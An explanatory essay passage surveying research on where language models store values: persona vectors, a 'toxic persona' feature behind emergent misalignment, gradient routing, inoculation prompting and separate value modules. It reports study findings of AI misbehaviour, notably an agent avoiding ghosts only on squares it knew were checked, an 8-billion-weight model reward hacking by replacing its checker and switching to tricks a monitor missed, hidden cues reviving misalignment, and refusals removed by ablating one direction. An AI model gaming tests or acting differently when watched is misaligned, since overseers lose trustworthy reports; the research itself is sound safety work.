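| Intrinsic | 1.74 |
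| Prompted | 2.21 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | 0.47 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | 1.62 |

The researchers found the directions using English text, but the directions also had effects in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. This suggests that they represent more than particular English words.

The prompted direction evidently contains something the intrinsic direction lacks, and part of it seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values. Steering models with the average difference also made them better at following instructions unrelated to values, such as marking gender in a translation. A researcher who looks for honesty by instructing a model to be honest may therefore find a direction that partly represents following instructions.

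The shared part reflected how Schwartz thinks human values are related. Benevolence, for example, was close to universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, and far from achievement. A model could learn these relationships just from text about people, so finding them doesn't show which values the model has.

A questionnaire also measures only how a model describes itself, but Han and colleagues tested behaviour in text-based games as well. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power made it seek more power and commit more ethical violations, while steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The directions therefore pass the change test for some behaviour. Stronger steering also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so the researchers chose a strength that lowered them by less than 5 points.

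### Is there a villain inside the model?

Several groups have looked for whole characters inside models instead of single values. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They found each one by comparing the model's activations when they told it to show the trait and when they told it to avoid it.

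In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for traits in GPT-4o without choosing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that affected its behaviour most.

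The most powerful of the ten features was one they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before an ordinary behavioural test detected the problem. Some misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The feature therefore works well both for detecting misalignment and for changing it.

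The toxic persona does not isolate a single value, however. A model with this persona may be more cruel, dishonest and power-hungry all at once, as we would expect from the persona selection model. The misalignment can also be reversed with little training. After Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, they suppressed the misalignment completely by fine-tuning the model on just 200 harmless examples.

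The toxic persona is also not a simple switch between good and bad. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become less active during fine-tuning that causes misalignment. Strengthening some of these features made misaligned models behave well again, but weakening them in the original model often had little effect. Losing the helpful assistant persona and gaining the toxic one may therefore be partly separate changes.

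In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. They selected 126 promising features, and steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that normally responds to requests for an evil assistant produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

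These features produced different kinds of misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to fantasies of being worshipped by the world, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. How much fine-tuning had raised a feature's activity did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause, and features that were good at causing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it. So a researcher can't assume that removing the most active feature will solve the problem.

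Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for texts that activated these features, and found many about fictional villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning models on these documents caused little misalignment, even when the researchers arranged them as questions and answers. But fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the documents made up to 10 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. One possible explanation is that models already represent such villains, and fine-tuning links one of them to the assistant's role. The human-written texts may have had little effect because they sounded so unlike an assistant.

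### Blocking a character during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two accounts of why training a model on bad advice about one subject changes its behaviour on others. The inference account is that the model treats the bad advice as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless with money too, so the model becomes reckless about both. The accumulation account is that the spread is a by-product of training, because the weight changes that make medical advice worse also happen to affect other behaviour, and these effects add up.

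If the inference account is right, a model should contain a representation of reckless speakers before anyone trains it on bad advice. Nadaf looked for this in Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations had to come from it.

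Nadaf extracted four directions in this way for each of four subjects. Each set of four defines a subspace, much as two directions on a table define its surface. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Most of this overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

The next experiment tested whether the model needs this subspace to become misaligned. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing the subspace from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

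The treatment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for giving the kind of advice in the training data fell from 0.90 to 0. The apparently almost perfect result on the change test therefore can't show that the spread is separable from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf also can't rule out that the model needs the subspace to portray any character, good or bad, because this experiment didn't test that ability.

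Removing the subspace after training worked much less well. When Nadaf removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model, about 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared. Three attempts to edit the weights after training failed. One edit subtracted the persona component from the changes made by fine-tuning, but this component was only 0.3 per cent of the total change. Another edit did not change the dose of the persona subspace needed to start making the model misaligned, and about 97 per cent of the subspace formed again where the edit should have cleared it. All three edits used the same simple method to translate directions in the activations into changes in the weights, so a better method might succeed.

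Nadaf concludes that the inference account fits the results better. The strongest reasons are that the subspace exists before fine-tuning and that adding it is enough to cause misalignment. But the account also predicts that insecure code requested for teaching should cause less misalignment than other insecure code, as it did for Betley and colleagues. The model's answers in Nadaf's fine-tuning runs did not show this. The misalignment rate was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the teaching code and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent with the ordinary insecure code. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of how the first training step changes the model's probabilities.

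This is one study of one model, and other models may behave differently. Nadaf reports that Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt, using models of two other sizes, also reduced misalignment by removing a persona direction during training. But when they steered a model away from the direction instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They think training compensated for the constant push by moving the model further the other way.

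### Why doesn't finding something show where to change it?

It seems natural to find where a model stores something and then change it there. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's representation of a name. For a sentence saying which city the Space Needle is in, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated

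recovery = (probability after restoring − scrambled probability) ÷ (original probability − scrambled probability)

A recovery of 1 would mean those layers were enough to bring the fact back completely. The researchers then edited one layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers.

The recovery at a layer was almost useless for predicting whether an edit there would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the recovery raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how poorly the recovery predicted success, because edits worked very well at every layer the researchers tried except the last, leaving little other variation to explain. Still, edits worked even in layers where the first method had found little sign of the fact.

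This can happen because every layer adds to the same running list of activations, so a change in one layer can override information that came from another. Similarly, an editor can correct a wrong date in an article without knowing how the reporter made the mistake. The experiment concerned facts, and nobody has done an equally thorough one for values. Still, Nadaf found a similar gap, since the activation directions that controlled misalignment were a poor guide to which weights to edit.

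Backup components make it harder to interpret experiments that disable parts of a model. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 predicts which person's name comes next in a sentence. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads partly took over. Honesty may have similar backups. A model can also learn a trait during training despite attempts to block it. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during fine-tuning, and the model learned the trait along other directions.

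Superposition may make some values harder to locate than others. Xu and colleagues cite the hypothesis that a network has dedicated neurons for features that are common and important in training, while other features share neurons. If that is right, honesty is more likely to have dedicated neurons than a model's attitude to being shut down, because honesty is relevant to many more of the training texts. An auditor might then find values that matter only in rare emergencies harder to locate than those that ordinary conversations already reveal.

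## Can designers make an AI keep its values in a separate part?

Designers can give an AI a separate component for its goals, and they can train a language model so that certain knowledge or bad habits end up in weights they can delete. It is harder to stop the rest of the system from learning preferences too. The experiments so far have isolated things researchers wanted to remove, not a value such as honesty that they wanted to keep.

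### A fixed objective beside a learned model

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design with a separate cost module. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible course of action, and the system looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost:

cost of a situation = built-in cost + critic's estimate of later built-in cost

The designers write the built-in cost, and training never changes it. LeCun suggested that this cost could make a robot "feel good" when its battery is full, when it meets something new, or when people near it are happy. The critic is a network that learns from experience which situations tend to lead to high built-in costs later.

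The critic inevitably learns some of the built-in preferences. Suppose a household robot has a built-in cost of 8 for waking the baby, and its critic has learned to predict that cost whenever the robot vacuums near the nursery. When the child is older, the designers reduce the cost to 0. The critic still adds nearly 8 to any plan to vacuum there, so the robot avoids vacuuming there until the critic has learned from the new costs. LeCun's design also lets the system turn slowly worked-out plans into quick habits, which would preserve old preferences in the same way.

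These leftovers are fairly harmless if the designers can retrain the critic and the habits. The world model could be a bigger problem, because parts trained together for one objective may stop representing anything that doesn't affect that objective. LeCun's world model learns mainly by predicting what it will observe, which should limit this loss.

### Predictors and short jobs

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It would try to explain why people say what they say instead of imitating them. People could use it to check another AI's plans, for example by asking how likely a plan is to cause serious harm and blocking it if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. The values would be in the question and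 the threshold, which people choose, but the Scientist AI would still have to learn what counts as harm.

A predictor could still acquire something like a preference if its forecasts affect what it forecasts. Predicting a bank run may cause one, so training that rewards accuracy could favour alarming forecasts that come true because people believe them. Training only on events that the forecasts can't influence would remove this incentive, but somebody could still build an agent around the predictor by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would make the most money and then takes that action.

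K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of many AI services, each with a bounded task. One might translate a contract and another design a bridge. Each would finish when it delivered the result, so neither would need a lasting goal that covered everything it did. This works less well for open-ended jobs. A system that runs a company for a year has to keep deciding what matters more, so it needs fairly stable priorities, even if it delegates every task to a narrow service.

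Many of today's assistants have a separate part for values only during training. Their developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers according to what people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. The finished assistant runs without the reward model, and whatever it has learned from the scores is somewhere in its own weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to control where in its weights a network stores what it learns.

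### Sending each lesson to chosen weights

During training, each weight changes according to its slope, which measures how much the network's error would rise if the weight rose slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply slopes by a mask that depends on the training example. In its simplest form,

change in a weight = −learning rate × mask × slope

Suppose a sentence about viruses gives weight A a slope of 2 and weight B a slope of 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training lowers A by 0.2 and B by 0.4. If the mask is 0 for A and 1 for B, only B changes, although the network still uses both weights to process the sentence.

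Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and penalised large values in the 32 numbers to encourage the halves to specialise. To check the result, they trained a new network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Choosing the training data alone doesn't produce such a clean split, because a network trained on only half of the digits can compress and redraw the others quite well.

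Routing a few examples can also affect related ones. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the running list of activations. That number also became linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this effect absorption. Once a part of the network has learned something useful about a topic, it reduces the errors on related examples, so the other weights have less to learn from them.

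Because of absorption, routing can work better than simply leaving unwanted texts out of the training data, which fails if nobody has labelled all of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter version called selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model that learned from Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology, and trained as follows:

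| Training text | While the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Everything is on | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as another subject | The reserved part is off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | Everything is on | All of them |

The researchers then set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general knowledge, the model was worse at biology than models that had never seen the articles labelled as biology. Restoring its biology knowledge took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance.

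Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a module each, so a developer could get 16 combinations of knowledge from one training run. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This matters for isolating values, because that later training does much to shape them.

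### Can routing separate goals?

One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments involved goals rather than knowledge of virology. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. They could see which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they could check. Trained with ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on squares the researchers could check and to go to nearby ghosts on squares they couldn't.

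For the routed version, the researchers built a network with two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When they saw the agent reach a diamond, only the diamond expert learned from that episode, and when they saw it reach a ghost, only the ghost expert did. After training, they set the gate to use only the diamond expert. The agent then did better than the alternatives even when the researchers could check only 1 per cent of the squares. When they could check 5 per cent, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

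This is the clearest case here of goals in separate parts, but each expert must have learned how to move around the grid as well as where to go. Duplicating that skill takes few resources in a network with 273,000 weights. An assistant that needed separate copies of its medical knowledge for honesty, kindness and caution would be very wasteful, and its developers would still have to decide which copy to use when the values conflicted.

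*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a language model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights had to combine numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It submitted an answer and a program to check that answer. It could cheat by replacing the checker with one that accepted anything, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle and solving that. An automatic monitor detected only the first of these tricks.

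When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the checker and learned to delete the rule instead, on about 26 per cent of its attempts. They then tried routing:

1. They added two small sets of new weights to the model, one to keep and one to throw away.
2. When the monitor detected cheating, only the disposable weights learned from the attempt, with a mask of 2 to strengthen the lesson. Both sets learned from all other attempts.
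3. They also trained the weights they meant to keep, with the disposable ones switched off, on programming problems that gave no opportunity to cheat.
4. They deleted the disposable weights.

Before the deletion, the model replaced the checker on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved honest puzzles about 16 percentage points more often than before training. A model with the same two sets of weights but no routing still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts.

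The model in this experiment never developed cheating that the monitor missed, so the experiment doesn't show that the disposable weights would have absorbed it. Deleting the rule would probably have gained the model little, since replacing the checker already worked. In six simpler tasks, though, smaller models learned both kinds of cheating, and deleting the disposable weights reduced both.

Ward and colleagues also trained a larger model on records of other models' programming work, half of which contained cheating, and then told it to cheat on 99 new tasks. After routing and deletion, it cheated on none of them, while the original model cheated on roughly 30 per cent. The original weights hadn't changed, which suggests that the weights the researchers kept made the model less inclined to cheat, or at least to follow that instruction. They trained only one model with each method, so the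 size of the effect is uncertain.

### Asking for bad behaviour to prevent it

Inoculation prompting ties a trait to an instruction instead of a set of weights. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English and often in capitals. Although every example contained both traits, the model had mostly learned just the capitals.

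They suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish unsurprising. A model that already predicts Spanish makes few errors on it, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

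The technique also works for worse traits. A model fine-tuned on insecure code was much less misaligned on unrelated questions if it was told during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant", though it still wrote insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated models against reward hacking by asking for code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. The models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection.

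But a model that no longer shows a trait may still have it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation and other common remedies by adding cues from the training data to ordinary questions. For example, they asked models that had learned to write insecure code to format their answers as text in the programming language Python. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

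| Training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users wanted for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The result in the last row differs from Betley and colleagues' original experiments, in which training on insecure code for teaching seemed to cause no wider misalignment. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers after the same training. Further training on good conversations removed nearly all of the misalignment, even when the cue was present.

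Inoculation can create cues that nobody would think to test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. When they asked the model for its name in that format, it said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The inoculation therefore fails the durability test, because a few familiar words can bring the trait back.

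Better training data reduces the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own inoculated answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent, and it disappeared under similar or opposite instructions. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in another model. These conditions are closer than the Hitler experiment to how companies train their assistants, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

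In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with removable weights. They train a small adapter to have the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. They then discard the first adapter. In one test, the data combined answers in French with reckless advice about extreme sports, and the finished model learned to answer in French but picked up much less of the misalignment. An adapter filled with random numbers did not protect the model in this way, so it matters that the first adapter has the trait.

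The simplest version of the adapter added no hidden triggers that the researchers could find in three tests where inoculation prompts had left some. An automated search for harmful responses also found none. But this version also weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep. Versions that preserved more of that trait suppressed the unwanted one less and left more hidden triggers.

*Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* proposes a related method, which freezes an adapter that produces a trait and trains the original model underneath it. This method can also link traits. In one experiment, it made a love of owls part of the misaligned character that fine-tuning brings out. In another, it made a model less likely to become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training. At least some connections between traits therefore depend on how people train the model.

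### What does separation cost?

Deleting a part can remove useful abilities. In Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, deleting the reserved part of a model with 700 million weights at first hurt its performance on ordinary text even more than on virology. A little further training restored most of its general performance but less of its virology performance. Ward and colleagues' models often performed worse on their tasks than models trained with penalties, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the disposable weights. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons.

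A separate part is also easier to tamper with. Roland and colleagues could restore a missing skill by gradually turning its module back on, and someone who stole a model could turn off its honesty module as easily. Refusals already have this weakness. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of 13 open chat models made them comply with harmful requests and barely affected their other abilities.

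A planner can exploit a flawed values module even if nobody tampers with it. The harder a system searches for plans that score well, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. For example, Ward and colleagues' penalty led the model to use a trick the monitor couldn't detect. Similarly, a robot with LeCun's built-in liking for happy people might discover that flattery makes them smile.

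To rule out flattery, the cost module would have to distinguish a deserved compliment from an empty one, which takes a lot of knowledge about people and the world. The module could get that knowledge from the world model, but then its values might shift whenever the world model learned something new. It could have its own copy of the knowledge instead, but then it would be neither small nor easy to inspect.

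Simple rules avoid this problem but give poor guidance in new cases. For example, a module that only penalised false sentences would let an assistant write a nurse a reference that was true but misleading because it left out that she was fired for stealing drugs.
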